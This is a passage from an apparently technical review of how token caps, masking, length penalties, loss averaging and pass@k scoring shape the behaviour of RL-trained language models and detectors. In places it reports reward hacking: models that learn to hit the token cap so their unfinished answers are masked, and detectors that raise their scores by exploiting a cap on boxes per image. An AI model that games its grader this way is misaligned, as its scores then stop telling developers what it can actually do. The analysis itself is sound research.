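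Pardo and colleagues showed the effect in a small grid with a prize of 50 in one corner and a prize of 20 in the opposite corner. Each move cost 1 point, and every episode ended after three steps. The same learning method produced three different policies:

| How training treated the time limit | What the agent learned |
|---|---|
| As a real ending, without telling the agent the time left | Go to the nearest prize, even if there isn't time to reach it |
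| As a real ending, telling the agent the time left | Go to the nearest prize if there is time, otherwise stay put |
| As an interruption, with the corrected update | Go to the more rewarding prize |

They also trained an agent to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with reward for moving forward. When they treated a limit of 300 steps as a real ending and told the agent how much time was left, it learned to throw itself forward at the last moment and would have fallen if the simulation had continued. With the corrected update, an agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

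The photo finish is the best policy if the task is to travel as far as possible in 300 steps, but it is a distortion if the researchers wanted a robot that can keep hopping and chose 300 steps only for convenience.

### How a token cap changes the reward

A language model's response ends when the model produces a special end marker or reaches the developers' cap on tokens. Reasoning models usually write their final answer last, so a response that reaches the cap often contains no answer, and the grader gives it 0.

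The correction used for robots is hard to apply with GRPO. It requires an estimate of the reward the agent would have received after the interruption, and GRPO doesn't estimate the value of unfinished answers. Developers therefore have to choose a score for them.

If unfinished answers score 0, then

average reward = P(finishing) × P(correct given finishing)

He, Liu and colleagues (2025) derive this formula in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* and point out that a model can raise its reward through either factor. Suppose a model finishes 60% of its answers and gets 60% of those right, for an average reward of 0.36. If it learns to finish 90% but gets only 50% of those right, its reward rises to 0.45.

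Training Skywork-OR1-Math-7B with a cap of about 8,000 tokens had a similar effect. At first, about 40% of answers hit the cap. That share fell sharply over the first 100 training steps, which accounts for most of the early rise in reward. The accuracy of finished answers also fell sharply and began to recover only after about step 100, so better answers contributed to the rise in reward only later.

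The drop doesn't necessarily mean the model's reasoning got worse. The problems on which it used to run out of room were probably harder than average, so finishing them would have lowered the average accuracy of finished answers even if the model did no worse on any single problem.

After training under the 8K cap, the model still answered briefly when the cap was raised. With a 32K cap on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the original model averaged about 12,500 tokens per answer, while the trained model averaged about 5,400 with comparable accuracy. This is a fairly clear case of absorption, though a useful one.

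### Masking and a sliding penalty

Giving an unfinished answer a score of 0 can penalize sound reasoning that only needed more space. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system built by ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, proposes two remedies.

The simpler option is masking, which leaves unfinished answers out of the calculation that updates the model. Training then doesn't directly change how likely the model is to produce them.

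The other is a penalty that grows gradually as an answer approaches the cap. The researchers allowed 16,384 tokens without penalty, followed by a buffer of 4,096 tokens, for a total cap of 20,480:

| Length of answer | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Up to 16,384 tokens | 0 |
| 16,384 to 20,480 tokens | (16,384 − length)/4,096 |
| Over 20,480 tokens | −1 |

The system adds this penalty to a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. An answer of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the buffer, so its penalty is −0.5, and its total reward is 0.5 if it is right and −1.5 if it is wrong. Even a right answer that uses the whole buffer gets 0, more than the −1 for a short wrong answer.

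The penalty lowers the reward gradually as a response gets longer, instead of all at once at the cap. Within the buffer, each additional 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by about 0.24 points. Since a right answer earns 2 points more than a wrong one, writing those tokens increases the expected reward only if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than about 12 percentage points. The penalty rate is also an arbitrary choice, since a buffer twice as long would halve it.

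Masking raised the system's score on AIME 2024 from 30 to 36. Another change brought it to 38, and the sliding penalty then raised it to 41. The researchers added their changes one after another, so the figures don't show how well each would work alone. The gain from the penalty is less certain. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, estimate that a score on AIME 2024 averaged over 32 attempts, as these were, has a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so a gain of three points is less than two standard deviations, even before allowing for differences between training runs.

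### What masking rewards

Masking can itself change which behavior pays, and the details matter. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a question, of which two are right, three are wrong and three hit the cap. Developers can mask the unfinished answers either before or after calculating GRPO's group average. The advantages are:

| Answer | Unfinished answers score 0 | Masked after averaging | Masked before averaging |
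|---|---|---|---|
| Right (2) | +1.73 | +1.73 | +1.22 |
| Wrong (3) | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.82 |
| Unfinished (3) | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Total for finished answers | +1.73 | +1.73 | 0 |

When unfinished answers score 0, training makes them less likely and, on balance, makes finished answers more likely. Masking after averaging removes the direct pressure against unfinished answers, but finished answers still have a positive total. Masking before averaging makes the advantages of finished answers cancel out, so training no longer favors finishing. (This ignores differences in length, which matter when training averages over tokens.)

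Both kinds of masking also make reaching the limit better for the model than giving a wrong answer. An unfinished answer works like an abstention, except that it doesn't include an "I don't know." A model graded only on finished answers can in effect influence which of its answers count, a general problem with scoring only selected outcomes.

He and colleagues tested all three treatments on a 7-billion-parameter model with an 8K cap. When they masked before averaging, the accuracy of finished answers kept rising, but so did the share of answers that hit the cap, and overall accuracy in training fell. They considered this a form of reward hacking. Masking after averaging gave results between those of the other two treatments.

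The arithmetic explains why the model stopped learning to finish, but not why it finished less and less often. Perhaps longer answers were right more often when they finished, so training favored length.

With a 32K cap at test time, the models from all three runs were equally accurate on AIME 2024. The researchers went back to scoring unfinished answers 0 because this gave the same accuracy with fewer tokens.

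### Why studies of masking disagree

Other experiments found that masking helps mainly when the cap is low. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba compared common training techniques on two versions of Qwen3-8B. Nvidia's AceReason-Nemotron 1.1 team trained a 7-billion-parameter model in stages with rising caps, running each stage with and without masking from the same starting point.

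| Experiment | Training cap | Effect of masking on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, Skywork | 8K | No gain |
| Liu and colleagues, Alibaba | 8K | Clear gain |
| Liu and colleagues, Alibaba | 20K | Much smaller gain |
| Liu and colleagues, Nvidia | 8K | Clear gain |
| Liu and colleagues, Nvidia | 16K | Small gain |
| Liu and colleagues, Nvidia | 24K | About equal |
| Liu and colleagues, Nvidia | 32K | Loss |

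The pattern probably arises because a low cap cuts off different kinds of answers than a high one. At 8K, many unfinished answers contain sound reasoning that needed more room, so penalizing them gives the model misleading feedback. At 20K, the Alibaba researchers found that many were repetitive or would never have ended, so masking them removes a useful penalty.

Masking reduced the share of unfinished answers that were stuck in repetition, which seems to point the other way. But the masked models also wrote longer answers at 20K than the unmasked ones. If masking let more sound answers run past the cap, the repetitive share would fall even if the models repeated themselves as often as before.

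In Nvidia's 32K stage, the model trained without masking scored 48.0 on version 6 of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, while the one trained with masking scored 45.1. The unmasked model still led by 48.7 to 45.7 when the researchers doubled the limit to 64K at test time, which suggests that it wasn't only better at fitting its answers into the limit. On mathematics its lead was about one point at 32K and less at 64K, which could be noise.

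The conflicting results at 8K are harder to explain. Nvidia's model initially hit the cap on about 30% of its answers, compared with about 40% for Skywork's, so Skywork's model should have had at least as much to gain from masking. The results for length also conflict, since masking kept answers from getting shorter in Skywork's runs, but Alibaba's masked models wrote shorter answers at 8K than its unmasked ones. The starting models, training problems and other settings all differed, so the cap alone isn't enough to predict whether masking will help.

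Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, tried partial masking on models that write code. They mask an unfinished answer only if it doesn't appear to be repeating itself, and then only with a certain probability. Performance rose quickly and then fell with full masking, but was more stable and ended higher with partial masking. Masking 30% of eligible answers lengthened answers about as fast as masking all of them.

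In the main comparison, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with the new method and a 4K-token cap scored 23.3 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 20.4 for a model trained with a version of DAPO. With 8K tokens at test time, its score rose to 24.0, while the DAPO model's stayed at 20.4. But the two methods also chose the training temperature, which controls how random the model's outputs are, differently, so masking may not account for the whole difference.

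The repetition test adds another arbitrary choice. It checks whether an answer's last 128 tokens match the 128 before them. As described, this would catch a loop that repeats every 64 tokens but miss one that repeats every 50, because 128 isn't a multiple of 50.

### When shorter answers are a distortion

A shorter answer is an improvement if it is as likely to be right, since it costs less and arrives sooner. To find out whether training with a cap has harmed a model, developers can test it with a much higher cap than it had in training. If it is less accurate than it was before that training, the cap has removed useful reasoning.

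By this test, Skywork's early 8K stage did no visible harm. An average over 30 problems could hide losses on the hardest ones, but later stages with higher caps increased both the length and the accuracy of answers. The researchers also compared a run that started at 8K and moved to 16K with one that used 16K throughout. Both reached about 60% accuracy on AIME 2024, and the first took about 100 fewer hours to train.

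During the 8K stage of Nvidia's training run, the model's average answer in training fell from over 5,000 tokens to around 4,000. Its score on AIME 2025 fell from 48.4 to 44.6, even with 32K tokens allowed at test time. After further training at 16K, its score rose to 56.7, while a model that skipped the 8K stage leveled off at 51.8. The researchers suspect that the model had learned an overly long style of reasoning by imitating the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and that the 8K cap pushed it toward more concise reasoning.

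Li and colleagues instead found that a low cap early in training reduced the length and variety of their models' answers, and that raising the cap later didn't fully reverse this. The effect was stronger with tighter caps and longer training, and beyond a certain point the models hardly recovered. Nvidia's results show at most weak signs of this. Extending the 8K stage from 1,200 to 2,300 steps lowered the later AIME 2025 score from 56.7 to 54.8, but scores on three other tests were about the same or slightly higher.

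The starting models may explain the difference. Skywork and Nvidia began with models that had learned to write very long reasoning by imitation, so a cap could remove padding. Li and colleagues mostly trained ordinary instruction-following models whose answers tended to grow during training, so a cap could stop them from developing longer reasoning. Their models also wrote code rather than mathematics. None of these studies tested the effect of the starting model by applying the same schedule of caps to both kinds.

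Answers can also get shorter without a tight cap. Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 text-based games and tested it on reasoning problems with a 32K cap:

| | Before training | After training on games |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that hit the cap | 22.55% | 6.54% |
| Average length | About 12,100 tokens | About 7,700 tokens |
| Accuracy | 56.04% | 63.48% |

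If answers that hit the cap were almost never right, then by the formula for average reward, the accuracy of finished answers fell from about 72% to 68%. The whole gain in overall accuracy could then have come from finishing more often. As with Skywork, accuracy on finished answers may have fallen only because the trained model finished harder problems.

Training on mathematics or code also reduced the share of answers that hit the cap, even though those runs allowed 32,768 tokens per answer and their rewards included no length penalty. Shorter answers after training are therefore weak evidence that a cap caused the change. Creus Castanyer and colleagues did not identify what caused the gain in accuracy.

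Their results also show that a test's cap can decide which training method looks best. With a cap of 2K or 8K, the model trained on mathematics was more accurate than the one trained on games. At 16K there was no clear difference, and at 32K the games model led by 63.48% to 62.29%. These comparisons rest on only one training run per method.

### A cap on detections per image

A limit on list length can affect selection in the same way. An object detector draws boxes around the things it finds in an image and gives each box a label and a confidence. The usual score is average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects in a class and ranks its correct boxes above its incorrect ones. Benchmarks calculate it for each class and then average over classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

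To keep the scoring calculation manageable, the LVIS benchmark counted at most 300 predicted boxes per image. *Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (Dave, Dollár and colleagues, 2021) showed that under this limit a detector could score higher by discarding boxes that were more likely to be right than the ones it kept.

Their simplest example limits a detector to two boxes. The detector has found two objects of class A with complete certainty and one possible object of class B with 80% confidence. If it submits its two most confident boxes, it scores 1 on class A and 0 on class B, for an average of 0.5. If it replaces one of the certain boxes with the uncertain one, it scores 0.5 on class A and an expected 0.8 on class B. The expected overall score rises to 0.65, although the list contains fewer correct boxes on average.

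The same trick worked on LVIS, where the researchers kept only an existing detector's 10,000 most confident boxes for each class across the whole validation set. This removed many boxes for common objects such as people, which made room for rarer ones under the limit of 300 boxes per image. Average precision rose from 22.6 to 23.8 overall and from 12.6 to 15.5 on rare classes, without any change to the detector. The researchers estimated that the overall gain was about as large as that from a typical new method published at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference.

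LVIS has more than a thousand classes but limited detectors to 300 boxes per image, so a detector couldn't submit even one box for each class. Raising the limit to 10,000 increased the score from 22.6 to 26.1. On COCO, an older benchmark with 80 classes, raising the limit from 100 to 10,000 changed the score only from 37.4 to 37.5.

Raising the limit would have made the results files too large, so Dave and colleagues proposed replacing it with a limit of 10,000 boxes per class across the whole dataset. Boxes for common objects then no longer compete with boxes for rare ones. The detector's score under the new limit is within 2% of its score with practically no limit, and the files only double in size.

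They then used the new rule to retest recently published improvements, including new loss functions and new ways of sampling the training images. Many of the reported gains didn't carry over. The researchers who developed those methods may not have intended to exploit the limit. But if they kept whatever raised the score, they would have favored methods that moved rare classes up the list, even when those methods were no better at detecting objects.

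## How averaging changes the length of answers

A model's answers can get longer or shorter during training even when the reward doesn't depend on length. One possible cause is the way the training program averages terms for thousands of tokens into a single number, which determines how much a long answer counts compared with a short one. Researchers in machine translation ran into a similar problem more than a decade ago.

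### Short translations from a smoothed BLEU score

BLEU, long the standard metric for machine translation, compares a system's output with human reference translations by multiplying two terms. The precision term looks at the output's single words and its sequences of two, three and four words, and combines the shares that also occur in the reference by taking their geometric mean. Precision alone would favor very short outputs made of safe words, so BLEU also has a brevity penalty. For an output of c words and a reference of r words,

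brevity penalty = 1, if c > r

brevity penalty = e^(1 − r/c), otherwise

BLEU adds up its counts over a whole test set, but some methods for tuning translation systems need a score for each sentence. A single sentence often has no matching four-word sequence, which makes its BLEU score zero. A common remedy, BLEU+1, adds one to both the number of matches and the number of sequences before dividing, but leaves the brevity penalty unchanged.

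Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012), in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, traced overly short translations partly to a mismatch within BLEU+1. The precision term adds a match, which amounts to assuming that the reference contains an extra word, but the brevity penalty still uses the original reference length. Their simplest fix adds one word to that length too.

Suppose a ten-word translation of a sentence with a ten-word reference matches six single words, three pairs, one triple and no sequence of four. Its last word matches nothing, so the system could delete it without losing a match:

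| | Keep the word | Delete the word |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed precision | 0.290 | 0.325 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 0.895 |
| BLEU+1 | 0.2900 | 0.2905 |
| Repaired brevity penalty | 0.905 | 0.801 |
| Repaired BLEU+1 | 0.262 | 0.260 |

BLEU+1 slightly favors the shorter translation, and the repaired score favors the longer one. The difference is tiny, but tuning repeats such comparisons over many sentences.

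Nakov and colleagues tested the repair on Arabic-to-English translation with a tuning method called PRO, which learns to prefer the higher-scoring of two translations. A length ratio of 1 means that the system's translations of the tuning set are as long as the references:

| Data | Length ratio with BLEU+1 | Length ratio after repair | Change in test BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | 0.981 | 0.988 | +0.20 |
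| IWSLT | 0.958 | 0.987 | +0.04 |
| IWSLT, tuning and test sets swapped | 0.952 | 0.991 | +0.65 |

Scoring each sentence separately was another cause, because a longer sentence elsewhere couldn't make up for a short one. When the researchers gave PRO a version of BLEU that kept running totals over many sentences, the length ratio was 1.000 on all three tuning sets.

The researchers also tried the reverse, switching MIRA, a tuning method that normally gets the length about right, to sentence-level BLEU+1. Its length ratio on IWSLT fell from 1.002 to 0.983. Only the score had changed, so this is good evidence that the score caused the shorter translations. PRO's translations were shorter still under the same score, so the tuning method also contributed.

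### A choice in the loss, not the published metric

The problem with BLEU was in the version researchers used for tuning, not in the scores they published. With GRPO, the choice of how to average over tokens is even further from the published metric. It is part of the loss, and is not used to calculate either the right-or-wrong training reward or a mathematics benchmark's accuracy score.

How to average is the same kind of choice as where to put a cutoff or a token cap. The goal of getting more answers right doesn't determine whether to weight every answer equally or every token equally. Both options are easy to defend, and they can produce different habits in the model. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) attributes these effects to normalization and averaging rather than to verifiable rewards themselves. Rewriting the benchmark would therefore not remove them.

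Programmers may make this choice without noticing. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, examined five popular open-source implementations of PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. All five divided the loss for each answer by the answer's length, although PPO's formula doesn't. The researchers suspect that the habit came from pretraining, where programs pack text into blocks of equal length, so dividing by length is the same as dividing by a constant.

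### Why wrong answers can get longer

Standard GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, averages over the tokens within each answer, and then averages over the answers. Apart from a factor that is the same for the whole group, each token's weight is

advantage / length of the answer

If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, averaging divides that penalty equally among its tokens, so each token gets a weight of −0.01 in a 100-token answer and −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer.

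A model writes one token at a time, so the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. To raise the average reward, training should push that whole sum up or down according to how the answer's reward compares with the group average. Dividing by length makes the push against a wrong 1,000-token answer a tenth as strong as the push against a wrong 100-token answer. Short wrong answers should therefore become rare sooner than long ones, so the remaining errors should be longer on average.

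The effect is reversed for right answers, because training reinforces short ones more strongly. Wrong answers should therefore get longer and right answers shorter. The average length of all answers could rise or fall, depending on whether right or wrong answers influence training more.

### How dividing by the spread changes the weight of questions

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. If a model solves a question with probability p and the reward is 1 or 0, the standard deviation is about √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 for a question the model solves half the time and 0.3 for one it solves 90% of the time.

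| | Solved 50% of the time | Solved 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, before dividing | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Wrong answer, before dividing | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Right answer, after dividing | +1 | +0.33 |
| Wrong answer, after dividing | −1 | −3 |
| Average size, before dividing | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Average size, after dividing | 1 | 0.6 |

The division raises the easier question's weight from 36% to 60% of the harder one's. A question the model solves 10% of the time gains weight in the same way. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias, because very easy and very hard questions gain weight relative to those in the middle, although they still count for less. Training for pass@k also changes how much each question counts.

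This second division determines which questions influence training most. It doesn't directly favor long or short answers, but it could affect length if answers to those questions tend to be longer.

### What changes under Dr. GRPO

Liu and colleagues proposed removing both divisions in a method they named Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". Each token's weight becomes

(reward − group average) / constant

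The constant can be the maximum number of tokens allowed. If it is 1,000, and the model solves the question half the time, every token of a wrong answer gets a weight of −0.0005, whatever the answer's length.

Liu and colleagues wanted to explain why answers from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO directly after pretraining, grew steadily longer. Many researchers took this growth as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its reasoning. Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO's division by answer length may have caused part of it.

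When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on mathematics problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, answers at first got longer as the reward rose. Later, when the reward was improving more slowly, answers kept getting longer under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited their length. On five mathematics benchmarks, wrong answers were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO, and the model's reasoning was about as good. In a Llama model with extra mathematics pretraining, reward and answer length also rose together under GRPO, and Dr. GRPO reduced the growth in length.

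The comparison is good evidence that the loss affected length, but it removed both divisions at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) changed the normalization choices one at a time on a model with about a billion parameters, but measured accuracy rather than length. After 80 training steps, two runs of Dr. GRPO got 52.9% and 54.4% of GSM8K problems right, compared with 52.6% for standard GRPO. The two Dr. GRPO runs differed by 1.5 points, almost as much as the larger gain over standard GRPO, which was 1.8 points.

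Wrong answers also grew more than right ones in other experiments with GRPO. *R²PO* (2026) compared answers to a small sample of 100 GSM8K problems before training and after 100 steps. Right answers stayed at 212 tokens on average, while wrong answers grew slightly, from 281 to 295.

*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect in Qwen-2.5-1.5B trained on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, right answers got slightly longer, while wrong ones first got shorter and then much longer. The growth seems to have come from training against wrong answers, because when the researchers trained only on right answers, wrong answers stayed about as long as right ones. The number of errors also fell in that run, so the growth under GRPO doesn't seem to be simply a result of the model solving the easier puzzles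 and leaving mostly errors on harder ones that need longer answers. These results fit the length-division explanation, though penalizing errors could lengthen answers in other ways too.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero itself provides less support. Liu and colleagues compared it with the model it started from on 500 mathematics questions, leaving out answers that hit the token limit:

| | Before training | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Growth |
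|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, characters | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Wrong answers, characters | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

Wrong answers didn't grow proportionally more than right ones, as they should have if the length division had caused most of the growth. This was despite the remaining errors probably being on harder questions. A habit of writing at length could have spread from wrong answers to right ones, but it is at least as plausible that answers grew because longer reasoning helped the model. The division may still have contributed, but these figures give little reason to think it was the main cause.

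### When the same division makes answers shorter

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that the length bias is fairly minor in GRPO because right and wrong answers usually have about equal influence on each training step. They found a much larger effect in Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a variant designed to make training more stable.

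The difference comes from clipping, which stops an update from pushing the model too far from its previous version. GRPO clips individual tokens when their probabilities have changed too much. GSPO clips all of an answer's tokens together when the probability of the whole answer has changed too much. With a common setting that gives right answers more room to change, GSPO clips more wrong answers than right ones. Right answers then dominate the update, and dividing by length favors the short ones.

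In otherwise identical runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text, answers grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. The researchers' repair, called LUSPO, multiplies each answer's loss by its length, which cancels GSPO's division. It made answers longer and more accurate in two text models:

| Model | Average length, GSPO | Average length, LUSPO | AIME 2024, GSPO | AIME 2024, LUSPO |
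|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 tokens | 3,940 tokens | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 tokens | 11,014 tokens | 76.7% | 83.6% |

Dr. GRPO and LUSPO both remove a division by length, but Dr. GRPO made answers shorter and LUSPO made them longer, so the division doesn't have a fixed effect on length. Training data also affects length. When the researchers added harder mathematics problems to the image model's training set, its answers stopped shrinking even under GSPO, though they were still longer under LUSPO.

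The same division can affect how many objects a vision model lists. According to *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), shorter lists were more likely to have positive advantages early in training, and GRPO gave their tokens more weight, which pushed the model toward reporting fewer objects.

### Why the size of the effect varies between models

Dividing by length matters more when a model's answers to the same question vary widely in length. If all the answers have 1,000 tokens, dividing by length is the same as dividing by a constant, and the answers get equal weight. If one answer has 100 tokens and another has 2,000, each token in the shorter answer gets 20 times the weight of a token in the longer one.

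Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, found this pattern in two small models. They measured how much answers to the same question varied in length, using the standard deviation divided by the mean. This ratio was 1.10 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 0.45 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to write long reasoning by imitation. With GRPO's per-answer average, the first model trained unstably and its wrong answers became much longer than its right ones, while the second trained stably. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

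It may also explain why Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, saw little change when they removed the length bias. They had trained the same distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, only on its right answers or only on its wrong ones. Limiting answers to 8,192 tokens lowered the AIME 2024 score by 5.3 points for the version trained on wrong answers and by 3.8 points for the version trained on right answers. The length division could have caused this difference, since it favors long answers among the wrong ones and short answers among the right ones.

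In a repeat of the experiment with the corrected loss, the drops were 4.9 and 3.7 points. The division therefore explains only a small part of the difference. The two models swapped places on AIME 2024 without the 8,192-token limit, but they were within a point of each other both times.

### Averaging over tokens has its own bias

Many developers avoid the per-answer average by adding up the loss over all the tokens in a group and dividing by the number of tokens, as DAPO does. Each token in the group then has the same weight before the advantage is applied, so a wrong answer's penalty per token doesn't shrink as the answer gets longer. *Learning When to Think* (2026) uses this average for a model that switches between brief and long reasoning, because the per-answer average would have weakened learning from the long answers the model needed for the hardest problems.

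Averaging within each answer first spreads the penalty for a wrong answer more thinly as the answer gets longer. *What Broke & Why* blames the per-token average for this effect and advises developers to average within each answer first, but the arithmetic doesn't support that diagnosis.

The per-token average has a different problem, because it gives longer answers more total weight. Suppose a group has four right answers of 500 tokens each and four wrong answers of 1,000 tokens each, with advantages of +1 and −1. The right answers contribute 2,000 tokens and the wrong answers 4,000, so the wrong answers have twice the total weight. *EviRover* (2026) likewise points out that the per-token average upsets GRPO's balance between positive and negative advantages whenever length correlates with advantage.

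Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Balanced Aggregation* that both standard averages are therefore biased. They instead average over tokens separately for right and wrong answers, then weight the two averages by the number of answers of each kind. In the example, this gives right and wrong answers equal total weight, but each token in a long wrong answer still counts as much as each token in a short wrong one.

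The word "bias" has two meanings in this dispute. The developers of Dr. GRPO call a loss biased if it departs from the formula for increasing the average reward. That formula gives longer answers more total weight because they contain more tokens. Huang and colleagues call this imbalance a bias because they think it makes training less stable. Removing one kind of bias can therefore introduce the other. Dr. GRPO's correction also makes training updates noisier, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*.

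Huang and colleagues trained two models on two sets of mathematics problems with each average, keeping the rest of the method the same. These are the average accuracies on six benchmarks at the end of training:

| Training problems and model | Per answer | Per token | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-17k, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| DAPO-17k, Qwen3-1.7B | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
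| Polaris, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Polaris, Qwen3-1.7B | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

The balanced average finished first in three of the four comparisons, but two of those leads were only 0.3 points. It had the highest peak accuracy in two comparisons, by about 0.4 points each time. The researchers treat Dr. GRPO as a per-token method, but it divides by a constant rather than the group's token count and drops the division by the spread of rewards. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how the balanced average compares with Dr. GRPO itself.

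Nohara and colleagues suggest that the per-token average suits Qwen2.5-Math-7B because its answers vary more in length, while the per-answer average suits Qwen3-1.7B because its right and wrong answers differ more in length. The final scores only partly support this, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher on DAPO-17k with the per-answer average than with the per-token one. But they also found that the per-answer average caused more trouble when lengths varied widely, so a developer could measure that variation before choosing an average.

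## Combining attempts and raters into one score

When a model answers the same question many times, or many people judge the same answer, someone has to decide how to combine the results into one score.

### Three scores for repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly on each attempt, and makes k independent attempts. Its average accuracy is p, however many attempts it makes. Pass@k is the probability that at least one attempt is right:

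pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

All-k success is the probability that every attempt is right:

all-k success = p^k

Many papers write all-k success as pass^k, which is easy to misread as pass@k.

Training on a score gives most weight to the questions where a small increase in p raises the score most. For average accuracy, every question has a weight of 1. Under pass@k, making one attempt slightly more likely to succeed helps only if the other k − 1 attempts all fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(k − 1). Raising p improves all k attempts, so the weight is k(1 − p)^(k − 1). Under all-k success, improving one attempt helps only if the others all succeed, so the weight is kp^(k − 1).

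With eight attempts, the scores and weights are:

| | Score at p = 0.1 | Weight at p = 0.1 | Score at p = 0.9 | Weight at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Pass@8 | 0.57 | 3.8 | Almost 1 | 0.0000008 |
| All-8 success | Almost 0 | 0.0000008 | 0.43 | 3.8 |

Pass@8 gives the hard question almost five million times the weight of the easy one, and all-8 success does the reverse. Compared with average accuracy, pass@8 gives extra weight only to questions the model solves less than about 26% of the time, and all-8 success only to those it solves more than about 74% of the time.

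Sometimes an evaluation's purpose determines which of these scores to use. Pass@100 is the right score for a computer-checked proof search with time for 100 attempts. If an agent handles the same kind of refund all day, all-k success is closer to what its owner needs. *What Broke & Why* recommends pass@1, which is average accuracy, for claims about reliability and pass@k for claims about capability, and warns against switching between them to make a result look better. But evaluators making a claim about capability still have to choose k, such as 8 or 64.

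Researchers usually estimate pass@k by making more than k attempts and calculating what fraction of the possible groups of k contain a success. If four of 16 attempts are right, 96% of the groups of eight contain at least one right answer, and none contains only right answers. *WRIT* (2026), a paper on agents that work with users over several turns, applies the same counting method to all-k success.

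### Training for pass@k

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) introduced a training method that lets developers choose k. The model makes 16 attempts at a question, and the method rewards each right answer according to the share of all possible groups of k attempts in which it is the only right one. With k = 8, a single right answer among the 16 gets a reward of 0.5, while each of four right answers gets about 0.06. If ten or more are right, none gets any reward, so the model stops learning from questions it already solves most of the time.

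The researchers trained Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B with different values of k and tested them on problems they hadn't seen in training:

| Model and test | Accuracy, k = 1 | Accuracy, k = 8 | Pass@16, k = 1 | Pass@16, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, mathematics | 22.2% | 20.7% | 42.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama, mathematics | 51.2% | 48.6% | 56.8% | 61.9% |
| Gemma, coding | 37.7% | 35.8% | 61.0% | 71.9% |
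| Llama, coding | 67.4% | 63.6% | 72.8% | 79.3% |

Training for pass@8 lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 4 points and raised pass@16 by 5 to 11 points. These figures are averages of three runs, with standard errors below one point for accuracy, so the smallest drop could be partly noise. But accuracy fell in all four comparisons.

In every comparison, the models trained with k = 2, 4, and 8 had the highest pass@2, pass@4, and pass@8, respectively. This is unusually direct evidence that an arbitrary evaluation choice can become trained-in behavior, because a developer could have defended any of these values, and each produced a model suited to its own number of attempts.

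Training for pass@k can also raise accuracy. On easy puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning, Gemma reached only 2% accuracy when trained with k = 1 but 27% with k = 8. During training, the k = 1 run solved only 12% of its puzzles at least once, compared with 84% for the k = 8 run. The larger k probably helped by encouraging the model to try more varied answers, which gave it more successes to learn from.

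In another experiment, Walder and Karkhanis trained with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to k = 1. The model kept an advantage on pass@k without losing accuracy. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports higher pass@k with no loss of accuracy, so the trade-off depends on the tasks and the training schedule.

It may also depend on the details of the method. Under Walder and Karkhanis's method, wrong answers earn 0 and right answers earn 0 or more, so the average reward is usually positive. In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026), Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues subtracted a baseline so that the rewards for each question averaged zero. This reduced the variance of training updates by 77% on a small Llama model and raised its pass@256 by 2.4%.

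### Why accuracy can fall

Training a model for accuracy, pass@k or all-k success can lower one of the others because the same model has to answer many questions. On any single question, raising p raises all three.

Suppose a model sees many questions that look the same to it. The right answer is A for 60% of them and B for the rest. It can always answer A, or it can answer A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time:

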